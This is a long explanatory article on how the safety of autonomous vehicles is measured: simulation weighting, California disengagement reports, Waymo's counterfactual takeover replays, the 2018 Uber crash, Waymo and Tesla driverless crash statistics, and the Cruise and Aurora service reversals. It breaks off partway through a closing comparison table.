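Most simulated driving is as uneventful as real driving. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained the other cars in a simulator to do something dangerous, such as cutting in front of the car under test, at moments when it would matter. The rest of the time, these cars drove as people do in recorded traffic.

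This makes crashes far too frequent, so the researchers weight each crash to correct for it. If a manoeuvre is 1,000 times as common in the simulator as in ordinary traffic, a crash that results from it counts as a thousandth of a crash. In a simulation of a two-lane highway, the tested car crashed in about 1 drive in 300. After weighting, the estimate matched the rate in ordinary simulated traffic, about 1 in 6 million.

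Each test was a drive of 400 metres. To estimate the crash rate to within 30%, the team needed 190 million drives in ordinary simulated traffic, or about 47 million miles. With the dangerous traffic, they needed an average of 91,000 drives, or about 23,000 miles, which is 2,100 times fewer. Across all their experiments, the dangerous traffic reduced the driving needed by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. They also drove a real car on test tracks among virtual traffic.

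The weighting guarantees only that the fast simulation gives the same answer, on average, as the slow one. If real drivers do things that the traffic model leaves out, both simulations will be wrong in the same way, and running more of them will make the answer more precise without correcting the error. A crash that the model treats as impossible gets zero weight, so it doesn't count toward the estimate.

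Many companies test dangerous scenarios without this weighting, which finds faults but doesn't show how much they matter. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Engineers could fix hundreds of such faults and barely improve safety, while ordinary driving tends to reveal the faults that cause frequent failures first. They conclude that neither scenario testing nor ordinary driving is always better, and that nobody yet has a rigorous way to decide when scenario testing should stop, how much risk remains afterwards or how a simulator's inaccuracies affect the answer.

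Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce test driving, including most of those above, and reached a similar conclusion. They found that all ten had gaps or other substantial shortcomings, and that none could fully replace driving on real roads.

### Why learner drivers don't have to prove it

No licensing test could measure a learner's crash rate, because doing so takes too many miles. At 12,000 miles a year, a teenager would have to drive for about 130 years without a crash to meet RAND's standard for crashes alone. A crash-free ten-mile test with an examiner would show, with 95% confidence, only that she averages less than one crash every 3.3 miles.

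States can still reasonably license a new teenage driver because they know what happened to earlier teenagers who met the same requirements. Drivers licensed at 16 in Ohio had about 130 crashes per 1,000 drivers in their first year. In Bayesian terms, the state has a strong prior based on the records of millions of similar learners, so the examiner only has to check that the applicant isn't unusually bad for a beginner.

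A short test is useful because learners are similar. A teenager who checks her mirrors and waits for a safe gap almost certainly also recognises a pedestrian in a Halloween costume and doesn't want to be hurt. Her mistakes will probably be the usual ones for new drivers. Crash records show that her risk isn't low, but the state knows roughly how large it is and has chosen to accept it.

A new driving system has no such population to draw on. A thousand cars running the same software are more like one learner driving in a thousand places than a thousand similar learners. A car that stops for every pedestrian in a test might still miss one wearing a costume. The systems most similar to it are its own earlier versions, but Betschinske and colleagues warn that even small changes to such a system can shift its behaviour enough to make earlier evidence unrepresentative. Other companies' systems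 are an even poorer guide because their sensors and training differ.

The machine therefore needs a long driving record of its own, because the state starts out knowing less about it than about people. Its cars all add to the same record, so that record can grow longer than any person's. At 12,000 miles a year for 55 years, 275 million miles is more than 400 lifetimes of driving. A fleet of 2,000 cars running day and night at RAND's 25 miles an hour would cover that distance in under eight months, though the miles would count as a single record only if nobody changed the software.

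## What tests with a safety driver can and cannot show

A safety driver's job is to stop a test car's mistakes from turning into crashes, and every mistake stopped this way is missing from the crash record. The record therefore describes the car and the safety driver together:

crashes per mile = dangerous errors per mile × share of errors the safety driver misses

A safety driver can hide how often a car makes dangerous errors. In an invented example, one car makes such an error every 10,000 miles and its safety driver catches 99% of them, while another makes one every 100,000 miles and its safety driver catches 90%. With their safety drivers, both cars crash once in a million miles, but without them the first would crash ten times as often as the second. A parent beside a learner hides weaknesses in the same way, which helps explain why teenagers' crash rate jumps when they start driving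 alone.

To judge the car by itself, a tester has to know how often the safety driver stepped in and what would have happened if the driver hadn't. California spent more than a decade collecting figures on the first, and Waymo has tried to calculate the second.

### California's disengagement reports

From 2014, California required companies testing self-driving cars on its public roads to report each year their mileage and their disengagements, the occasions when the safety driver took control because of a technical failure or some other concern. The press ranked the companies by miles driven per disengagement. In 2019 Waymo drove 13,219 miles per disengagement and Cruise, backed by General Motors, drove 12,221, according to Claims Journal. The start-up Zoox drove about 1,700 and Apple 118.

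Autonomous vehicle permit holders in California logged more than 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). That is about twice the previous year's total of 4.5 million, 3.9 million of them with a safety driver (California DMV, *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders*, 2025). Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, gives the figures for three companies in *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go 700 Miles*.

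| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Zoox's cars do three times as well as Waymo's on this measure, but Waymo's figure leaves out its established driverless taxis. Companies don't have to report disengagements for driving under a deployment permit, which covers commercial service. The miles Waymo does report come from testing, which probably involves the roads and vehicles its software has driven least.

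Waymo's figure has also grown surprisingly slowly since 2019. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) reports a rise from 5,600 to 11,000 in a single year, but in the six years after 2019 the figure rose only from 13,219 to 19,234. During those six years Waymo went from a small service near Phoenix, usually with safety drivers, to driverless taxis in several cities, including San Francisco and Los Angeles. The figure improved by less than half over that period, so it can't be a very close measure of readiness.

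Disengagement rates are hard to compare partly because companies test on different roads. Cruise did all its Californian testing in San Francisco, while others also used suburbs and freeways, where safety drivers usually need to step in less often. Tesla reported one 12-mile drive in 2019 with no disengagements, which would rank it first by this measure. Companies also disagree about what to count as a disengagement, and Robohub calls the result "a messy statistic".

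Judging companies by their disengagements may even make testing more dangerous. Chris Urmson, then chief executive of the self-driving company Aurora, told Claims Journal that it creates an "odd incentive" because safety drivers feel pressure not to take over. A driver who waits to see whether the car will correct its mistake improves the company's figure but has less time to act if it doesn't.

Companies had an obvious interest in discrediting the public disengagement reports. Jim McPherson, a lawyer who specialises in self-driving cars, thought some of their objections were valid and others "disingenuous", because the companies were not explaining the circumstances of each disengagement well enough. The state never intended the reports for comparing companies, and it has now abandoned them. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says that the reports offered no "meaningful safety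 insights" because they included precautionary and routine takeovers.

Under the rules that California adopted in April 2026, companies testing cars must instead report:

- each system failure that made the safety driver take over, with the time, place and cause in plain language;
- each time the system brakes hard on a road with a limit of 35 miles an hour or more, shedding at least 7 miles an hour;
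- each time a driverless car gets stuck and a person has to move it;
- the miles driven, with and without a safety driver;
- crashes, in the detail that federal regulators ask for.

Hard braking is probably the most useful addition, because it doesn't depend on when a safety driver chooses to intervene. The company must also report what the system identified as the reason for braking, including "no recognized object", so the reports will show needless braking. But if a car fails to brake for a pedestrian, there is no braking event to report.

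Companies still have to judge what belongs in the report of system failures. The California DMV defines such a failure as a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably. If a car misjudges a gap and the safety driver takes over, the company might argue that the system was working as designed and leave the takeover out. But it can't leave out a failure just because its own simulation predicted no crash.

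### Replaying the takeover

This kind of simulation is called counterfactual because it estimates what would have happened if the safety driver had done nothing. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix with safety drivers in 2019. It also covers 65,000 driverless miles from 2019 and the first nine months of 2020. The roads had speed limits of up to 45 miles an hour, and the cars drove at all hours but not in heavy rain or dust storms.

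For each takeover, the team worked through four steps:

1. They gave the driving software the car's position, speed and sensor recordings from the moment before the takeover, and let it drive a simulated car for the next few seconds.
2. They checked whether the simulated car ever occupied the same space as another road user, whose recorded movements they left unchanged.
3. If it did, they replaced that road user's recorded movements with a model of how a person would brake or swerve to avoid a collision.
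4. If the two still touched, they estimated the severity from the speed, the angle and what the car hit.

The third step is necessary because people react to what a car does. Suppose a Waymo car begins to slow for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross, and the safety driver takes over and keeps going, so the driver behind never has to brake. If the simulation leaves that driver's movements unchanged, the car behind hits the slowing Waymo, a collision that a real driver would probably have avoided.

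In more than 99.9% of takeovers, the replay produced no contact. The rest, together with the contacts that really happened, came to 47.

| Estimated severity | Actual contacts | Simulated contacts |
|---|---|---|
| No injury expected | 14 | 16 |
| Minor injury possible, no airbag | 1 | 8 |
| Minor injury possible, airbag in at least one vehicle | 3 | 5 |
| Severe or life-threatening injury | 0 | 0 |

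The safety drivers prevented 27 of the 29 simulated contacts. The other two happened on the road, but would have been worse without the takeover. Of the 17 contacts serious enough to risk an injury, 13 come from the simulation, so a count of actual crashes would have left out most of them.

The disengagement rate also depends heavily on how a disengagement is defined. The 27 prevented contacts made up less than 0.1% of takeovers, so there must have been more than 27,000 takeovers, or at least one every 226 miles. In California that year, Waymo reported one every 13,219 miles. Schwall and colleagues count every time the automated mode went off, whereas the state's definition covered only certain takeovers relevant to safety. The roads also differed, but that is unlikely to explain a nearly sixtyfold gap.

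Adding actual and simulated contacts together should also make the total depend less on how alert the safety drivers were, because an error counts as a simulated contact if the driver catches it and as an actual one if the driver misses it. This works only to the extent that the simulation correctly predicts what would have happened if the driver had not intervened.

### The simulated behaviour of other people

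The simulation is least reliable when its result depends on what another person would have done. One of the eight most serious contacts involved a car coming the wrong way down the Waymo's lane late at night. In the simulation, the Waymo braked to a stop and the other car hit it at 29 miles an hour. The team assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to react. If that driver would have swerved, the simulation counted a crash that would not have happened.

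Errors in the other direction are more worrying. Waymo's model gives one response to each situation, although real people vary, and a distracted driver might have crashed where the modelled one stopped in time. Suppose a Waymo car brakes hard and a car is following 1.5 seconds behind at the same speed. If both brake equally hard, they collide only if the second driver takes longer than 1.5 seconds to react. A model that always reacts in 1.2 seconds will never produce a collision. If one real driver in 20 takes longer than 1.5 seconds, 100 such takeovers would hide about five collisions, and the simulation would report none. (These reaction times are invented, but the problem arises with any model that gives a single response.)

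Schwall and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest giving each replay a range of possible outcomes, each with a probability. They also leave out any second collision after the first. That omission probably matters less, because in police records for similar roads, 95% of fatal collisions between vehicles involve either no further collision or one that is no worse. Outsiders can't easily check the rest, because the model of human behaviour is proprietary.

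In 2020 there was too little driverless driving to check the predictions well. The supervised miles gave a rate of about one contact per 130,000 miles, so the 65,000 driverless miles should have produced half a contact on average. There was one, when another vehicle ran into the back of a Waymo car. That result is compatible with the predicted rate, but also with much higher or lower rates.

### When the safety driver isn't watching

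On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car fitted with Uber's driving system killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report of the federal accident investigators, reconstructs the last few seconds:

- **About 6 seconds before impact**, the safety driver looked down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show.
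- **At 5.6 seconds**, the system detected the woman. It classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other", and ignored her earlier positions each time the label changed, so it couldn't predict her path.
- **At 1.2 seconds**, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to hold off hard braking for one second in case of a false alarm, and not to use emergency braking merely to soften a crash.
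- **At about 1 second**, the safety driver looked up. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour.

Uber's design relied on an attentive driver, who would have had two to four seconds to begin a response. The company had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving because its radar could interfere with Uber's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, and its system avoided her in 17 of them.

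The safety driver had completed three weeks of training and driven the route 73 times in automated mode. She had received a performance award for the previous quarter. On the night of the crash, she looked down for nearly a third of the trip, including 26.5 seconds straight on an earlier pass through the same stretch of road. Uber filmed its safety drivers, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. About five months before the crash, the company had also stopped putting a second operator in each car.

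Uber's record before that night would not have given much warning. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. In the preceding 18 months they had been in 37 crashes and incidents, and in 33 of these another vehicle hit the Uber car. Other people's mistakes also contributed to nearly all of Waymo's 47 contacts, which is less reassuring given Uber's similar record.

Uber's safety drivers told investigators that they occasionally encountered people crossing away from a crosswalk, and their training covered this. The software made no allowance for such pedestrians. Presumably no one was hurt in the earlier encounters because the drivers intervened or the pedestrians kept out of the way. Replaying those encounters without the drivers' interventions might well have exposed the fault.

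### Why supervision is weakest just before release

The NTSB calls the safety driver's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that nearly always works. It cites evidence from air traffic control, aviation and simulated industrial monitoring, and concludes that people are worse at noticing failures when failures are rare. This pattern matters for testing cars even though, as *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) notes, the term "automation complacency" is disputed.

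Attention can fade even when a driver is honest and diligent. *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving* (2024) recorded drivers' brain activity on a test track and found more fatigue and more underload (having too little to do to stay alert) at Level 3. This is only indirect evidence about safety drivers, because a Level 3 driver is allowed to stop watching the road until the system signals for help.

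*Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021), a survey, reports that drivers look away from the road more under automation. But it also cites an analysis of many studies, which found that drivers who were told or motivated to watch the traffic understood it better under automation than when driving themselves. Schwall and colleagues expect this to be true of Waymo's safety drivers, whom the company selects for good driving records, trains and monitors for drowsiness. Uber's safety driver had instructions to watch the road too, so instructions are not enough unless someone checks that drivers follow them. After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift and installed cameras that raise an alert when the driver looks away for several seconds.

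Even a well-managed safety driver gets very little practice at preventing collisions. Waymo's safety drivers prevented 27 contacts in 6.1 million miles, or one every 226,000 miles. A driver covering 150 miles a shift would prevent one about every 1,500 shifts, or roughly six years of work. *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (2023) also concludes that supervision gets harder as the system matures, and argues that a safety case for road testing has to consider how well people can supervise the system given its pattern of failures.

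An improving car can therefore make testing more dangerous. Suppose the car that makes a dangerous error every 10,000 miles improves tenfold, but the share of errors its safety driver misses rises from 1% to 20%. The car and driver together would then crash every 500,000 miles, twice as often as before. The 20% is invented, and Uber couldn't have supplied its own figure because it hardly ever checked on its safety drivers. Removing the safety driver would still be worse, since the car alone would crash every 100,000 miles. But a company can't assume that the supervised crash rate will fall as its car improves.

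### What supervised miles are good for

Supervised driving measures frequent errors well. Schwall and colleagues say that 6.1 million miles is enough to detect moderate or large differences in the rate of minor contacts, but not to measure the rate of severe ones. By the zero-failure bound, seeing no severe contacts in that distance gives 95% confidence only that they happen less than once every 2 million miles, even if every simulation was right.

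Waymo's cars never ran off the road or hit a fixed object, in reality or in simulation. Such crashes, together with rollovers, account for 27% of deaths in crashes of human-driven cars on comparable American roads. This is good evidence that Waymo's cars could keep to the road in ordinary conditions, because frequent errors in doing so would have led to some of these crashes.

The log of a supervised test also shows how much of the operating domain the car has covered. An assessor can check the log for missing junctions, times of day and kinds of weather without waiting for anything to go wrong. Waymo's Phoenix data, for example, do not cover freeways. Total mileage is a poor guide to coverage, since Uber's 50,000 trips on one route mostly repeated the same streets.

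Finally, supervised tests can show whether a new version of the software is better than the last. Waymo adds each takeover to a library of situations and tests later versions on them. This comparison makes the new version look better than it is if engineers used the same situations to improve it. For this reason, Schwall and colleagues replayed each takeover with the software that was in the car at the time, not the latest version, which already reflected lessons from 2019.

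Disengagement counts are also more useful for following one company over time than for ranking several. Consumer Watchdog reports that Nuro's cars went from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025, and treats the fall as a sign that the company is not ready to carry passengers. That may be right, but Nuro was also preparing a new robotaxi with Uber and the carmaker Lucid, and a change of vehicle, route or takeover policy could produce the same drop. Finding the cause would require reviewing what the car was doing at each of the 244 takeovers.

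## What happened when the safety driver was removed

Waymo's cars had driven more than 20 million miles, nearly all of them supervised, before its driverless taxi service opened to the public in October 2020. The first 10 million miles took ten years and the next 10 million took one, as Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

In early 2023, Waymo completed its first million rider-only miles, meaning miles with no human driver in the car. Waymo (2023) counted two collisions in that distance that a human driver would typically have reported to the police. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have about four per million miles, but by chance they would have two or fewer in nearly a quarter of million-mile stretches, so the result was encouraging but could not show that the car was better than a human driver.

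By the end of June 2026 the total was 271.3 million miles, about a third of them in Phoenix and most of the rest in the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. Waymo publishes a running comparison with human drivers on its Safety Impact page. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages published there.

| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
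|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | −86% |

The Waymo column counts crashes regardless of fault. Nearly half of the injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions, the type in which Waymo improves least on human drivers.

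The comparison depends on the human column, or human benchmark, which Waymo's researchers built in four steps:

1. They took police-reported crashes and miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates, keeping only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways.
2. They counted crashed vehicles, not crashes. When two human drivers collide, both cars belong to the human record, but when a Waymo hits a human driver, only one car belongs to Waymo's. Nationally there were 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles in 2022, so using the wrong one would make an equally safe fleet look about 70% worse than people.
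3. For injuries, they raised the human rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that never reach the police. They made no such correction for airbags or serious injuries.
4. They weighted each part of a city by how much Waymo drives there, because dense districts have more crashes.

The third step makes only a moderate difference. Without it, the human injury rate falls from 3.77 to about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's 0.67 is still 74% lower. The fourth step is harder to judge from outside, although Waymo publishes the mileage data needed to repeat it. The serious-injury count may be slightly low, because Waymo classifies those crashes from police reports and marks a case as unknown when it can't get the report in time. Even if the true number were nine instead of three, the reduction would still be 84%.

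These miles come from many versions of the software. Under the strict rule that test results apply only to the version tested, nobody could add them up. Waymo answers that dividing the miles by version would leave too few to compare, and that researchers commonly pool different versions of a safety technology. Pooling them is reasonable for measuring how the service has affected road safety. The record is indirect evidence about the next software update, because it shows that Waymo's way of approving updates has worked well so far.

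### An outside count by the insurance institute

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, published its own comparison, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, in July 2026. IIHS went through the crash reports that companies had filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, from 2021 to 2024.

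Driverless-car companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, while human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. After removing duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes, the researchers therefore judged from each remaining report whether a reasonable person would have called the police. A crash that deployed an airbag counted, but one in which a person complained of pain and then left the scene did not. Of 736 crashes with the automation engaged, 22% met this standard, including 64 involving Waymo's driverless cars over about 50 million miles.

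Waymo had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same cities, according to Smart Cities Dive. The researchers' judgements about which crashes people would report are subjective. But at the human rate Waymo would have had about 203 such crashes, so the researchers would have had to miss nearly 140 to erase the difference. They probably counted too many instead, since people often fail to report crashes that they should.

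Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. Waymo had begun only limited service in Austin in 2024, so the Austin figure is based on few miles and could easily be due to chance. By June 2026 its cars had driven 21 million miles there and, by Waymo's count, had 84% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark.

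In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes, while the institute found 35% fewer. The two figures cover different years and different kinds of crash, so both may be right. Waymo's figure also relies on a very high human benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than three times the one for Phoenix. A cautious estimate for dense city streets should probably give the 35% some weight. Across all four cities, the institute found 81% fewer injury crashes, almost exactly Waymo's figure.

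*Rise of the machines* reports that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often. Most of the injuries in Waymo's front-to-rear crashes therefore probably happened when another driver hit the Waymo.

### Why the record says little about deaths

Human drivers would cause about three deaths over Waymo's distance at the rate Kalra and Paddock used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately, but its most serious category, which includes any fatal crashes, contains three crashes, so between zero and three were fatal. Three would match the average driver, and zero would be good, although an average driver would have about a 5% chance of causing no deaths over that distance.

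If Waymo's cars cut deaths by 80%, similar to their reduction in injuries, a test that allowed up to two deaths in about 580 million miles would have an 87% chance of confirming that they are safer than human drivers. Waymo has driven less than half that distance, and the company says this is too few miles for a statistical test of deaths.

Waymo researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with Waymo's software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo also points out that its cars don't speed and have no driver who could be drunk or looking at a phone. These are good reasons to expect fewer deaths in the kinds of crashes that people cause. But because people caused all the reconstructed crashes, they can't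 show whether the software would make fatal mistakes that a human wouldn't.

### Objections to the comparison

Critics have said Waymo's driving is too easy. Its comparison leaves out freeways, and none of its main cities gets much snow. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes, and that Waymo did not drive on them during the period IIHS studied. The human benchmark on Waymo's page also excludes freeways, so the comparison is fair on this point, but it does not support claims about freeway driving. Waymo has not adjusted for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages.

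Waymo's cars are often empty, so there are fewer people in them to injure. Waymo replies, persuasively, that its injury count includes people in other vehicles and on foot, and that an airbag deploys whether or not anyone is sitting behind it. Crashes in which an airbag deployed are down by 82%, the same as injuries.

Because remote staff help the cars, the record may not reflect the car's driving alone. Waymo says that its staff give the car information when it requests help, and that an outside audit found the arrangement consistent with industry practice. A safety driver can brake within a second, but a person answering a query from an office would respond too late to save a car that has just pulled out in front of a lorry. Remote staff might still prevent crashes by guiding a car out of a bad position, so the record is best read as that of a car with occasional advice. A company whose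 fleet grew faster than its remote staff couldn't count on the same results.

The average human driver is also a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk or half asleep. Waymo has no good way to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers, since nobody records how many miles such people drive. The closest available comparison is a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles of driving, led by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, which have better safety equipment.

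Anyone can download Waymo's list of crashes and check it against the federal reports, and IIHS reached a similar result by another method. Both facts help answer the complaint that Waymo chose its own benchmarks. The evidence isn't completely independent, because every calculation depends on mileage that Waymo supplies voluntarily. It is still much better than what any other company offers, and IIHS could not calculate crash rates for the others because none of them provided their driverless mileage.

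### Tesla's 10 billion miles

In January 2026 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that roughly 10 billion miles of training data were needed for safe unsupervised driving. In 2016 he had expected regulators worldwide to want about 6 billion miles.

Tesla collects these miles from customers who use its driver assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised). The fleet passed 10 billion miles by May and reached 16.7 billion by late October, according to Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km*. The system in customers' cars remained driver assistance even after the fleet passed 10 billion miles. In January, four months before the fleet reached that total, Tesla had already begun running a few taxis without a supervisor inside.

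Musk's figure was an estimate of the data needed to train a good driver. Even if correct, it would not show when a particular car had become one. Tesla reports one serious collision per 6 million miles with the system engaged. That is nine times the distance it estimates for the average American driver, and three times the distance for people driving Teslas by hand with active safety features. But these figures, like any supervised record, describe the person and the system together, so they can't show that the car is ready to drive alone.

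Tesla's taxi service, Robotaxi, is more relevant. It opened in Austin in June 2025 with an employee called a safety monitor in each car. CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* (2026) counts 14 crashes by January 2026 in federal reports, two of which caused minor injuries. Fortune (2026) reports that the trade site Electrek calculated one crash per 57,000 miles over about 800,000 miles, nearly four times the rate Tesla gives for human drivers.

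Electrek's comparison is unfair to Tesla. The 14 crashes include a car that backed into a pole or tree at 1 mile an hour, while Tesla's figures for human drivers count only collisions that set off an airbag or change the car's speed by at least 5 miles an hour. But the 14 crashes happened with a safety monitor aboard, so they may understate how often the cars would have crashed without one.

### What Tesla's driverless record can show

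Tesla began removing the safety monitors from its robotaxis on 22 January 2026, starting with "a few" cars (EVXL, *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles*, 2026). In July, Tesla's head of AI told investors that the cars without monitors had driven more than 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*, 2026). The blog Live in the Future calculated that an average human driver would have about a 35% chance of the same result.

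The service had passed one million unsupervised miles by 3 September (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). Tesla estimates that human drivers would have about three injury crashes in that distance. By the zero-failure bound, a million miles without an injury would be just enough to show, with about 95% confidence, that the cars injure people less often than human drivers do on similar roads. It would show almost nothing about deaths, because an average driver has a 99% chance of going a million miles without a death.

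Whether Tesla has driven a million driverless miles without an injury depends on which collisions are counted. Its safety report, summarised in Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026), lists no injuries in 3.1 million driverless miles up to 18 October. The injury count includes only collisions in which the robotaxi made the first contact. It leaves out, for example, a crash in which another vehicle knocked an SUV into a stopped robotaxi and the SUV's occupant went to hospital. The same rule would remove many of the injuries from Waymo's count, because someone else often hit the Waymo.

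A federal report from Dallas is harder to reconcile with the figure of zero. In September, a robotaxi drove over a pothole near a work zone at about 29 miles an hour, and one of its two riders reported seeking medical care, according to The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*.

Adding both cases gives at least two injury crashes over 3.1 million miles, a distance over which Tesla expects human drivers to have about nine. At that human rate, two or fewer crashes would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so the record is still better than a human's if the count is complete and the driving is comparable, though neither is certain. TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi* (2026) reports that the cars stay off highways, that rides in Austin run until midnight, and that NHTSA is examining complaints of robotaxis speeding near schools. Only 113,000 of the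 3.1 million miles were in rain.

Crashes of all kinds are more common. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts 43 Robotaxi crashes in the federal reports up to September, 24 of them driverless. The driverless cars covered nearly 2 million miles, so they crashed about once every 80,000 miles. Most of the crashes were minor. Across all 43 reports, the median speed before the crash was 1 mile an hour and the highest was 29 (UA.News, *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight US crashes in two months*, 2026).

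Tesla's driverless cars had nine crashes up to the end of July, over roughly 400,000 miles, then nine in August over about 600,000 and six in September over nearly a million. If anything, the crash rate fell, though the numbers are small, so the count doesn't support the newsletter's headline or its claim that crashes grew faster than miles. How Tesla's rate compares with that of human drivers depends on how many of the 24 crashes a person would have reported to the police. Tesla's rate would be 2.6 per million miles if 22% were reportable, as in the IIHS study, and 6 if half were. The human rate is 4.06. To find the actual share, someone would have to read the crash reports one by one, as IIHS did for Waymo.

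For a long time only Tesla and the regulator could read the descriptions of Tesla's crashes, because the company had them blacked out as confidential. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that the descriptions are now public, and that at least two crashes happened while a remote operator was driving. Motorhead has since counted five, three of them after the monitors left, and found no such case among more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox. Tesla's remote staff can steer the car, while Waymo's only advise it. The objection about remote helpers is therefore stronger against Tesla, since a person drove some of its driverless miles remotely.

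The service is growing quickly. On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari could not establish whether the total includes supervised driving. Tesla's count of driverless miles was about 3.6 million on 25 October, up about half a million in a week. It would have had to grow more than twice as fast to reach 10 million by 2 December without supervised miles.

The same day, Tesla enlarged its Austin area from 442 to 690 square miles, and Musk indicated that highway driving would follow soon (Teslarati, *Tesla expands Austin Robotaxi geofence to include major suburbs*, 2026). In one week of October, Tesla's cars drove more miles in Austin than Waymo's did, although Waymo's still drove seven times as many nationally (Lambert, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, 2026). Highway driving will need separate evidence, because the highest speed in any of the 43 crash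 reports is below normal highway speed.

### Two releases that companies reversed

Cruise's cars had covered about 5 million driverless miles by October 2023. On the night of 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road, and the impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but struck her and stopped on top of her. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

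The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. According to the DMV, the company had first shown officials video that ended before the car began to drag the woman. Cruise then stopped driverless operation across the country and recalled 950 cars to update their software. A little over a year later, its backer, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business.

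More supervised miles would almost certainly not have exposed this fault. In its recall announcement, Cruise estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The company would have had to drive between 30 million and 300 million miles to have a 95% chance of encountering one. A safety driver who had just hit someone would also have kept the car still, so the company would have seen the dangerous manoeuvre only if somebody thought to replay the event without the driver's intervention.

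Engineers could have found the flaw much sooner with a specific test. They could have asked what the car should do after each type of collision, including one that leaves a person underneath, and tried it with a dummy on a test track. Pulling over is sensible after most minor crashes, which is presumably why Cruise programmed the car to do it, and finding the exception takes a careful analysis of hazards. More miles of driving also could not have addressed the DMV's other reason for suspending Cruise's permits, which was that it no longer trusted what the company told it.

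Aurora, which makes driving systems for lorries, began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston at the start of May 2025, after about 3 million miles of supervised hauls. Later that month it put a person back in the driver's seat. Its chief executive, Chris Urmson, said the lorry's manufacturer, PACCAR, had asked for this because the lorry contained prototype parts. He said that the observer was not needed for safety and that the system would still do all the driving.

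Aurora published nothing that suggested a driving error, so more supervised miles of the same kind would not have resolved the issue. They might have helped show that the prototype parts were durable, but the decision depended on whether PACCAR would accept its truck running with an empty seat. The later miles are also harder to classify because the observer sat at the controls and, despite instructions not to drive, could still intervene in an emergency. That makes them weaker evidence of what happens when nobody can intervene.

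### How the four releases compare

| Service | Supervised miles before release | First step | Evidence available to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, Phoenix, 2020 | More than 20 million | 65,000 driverless miles from 2019 to September 2020 | Actual and simulated contacts over 6.1 million miles; later, full crash and mileage files |
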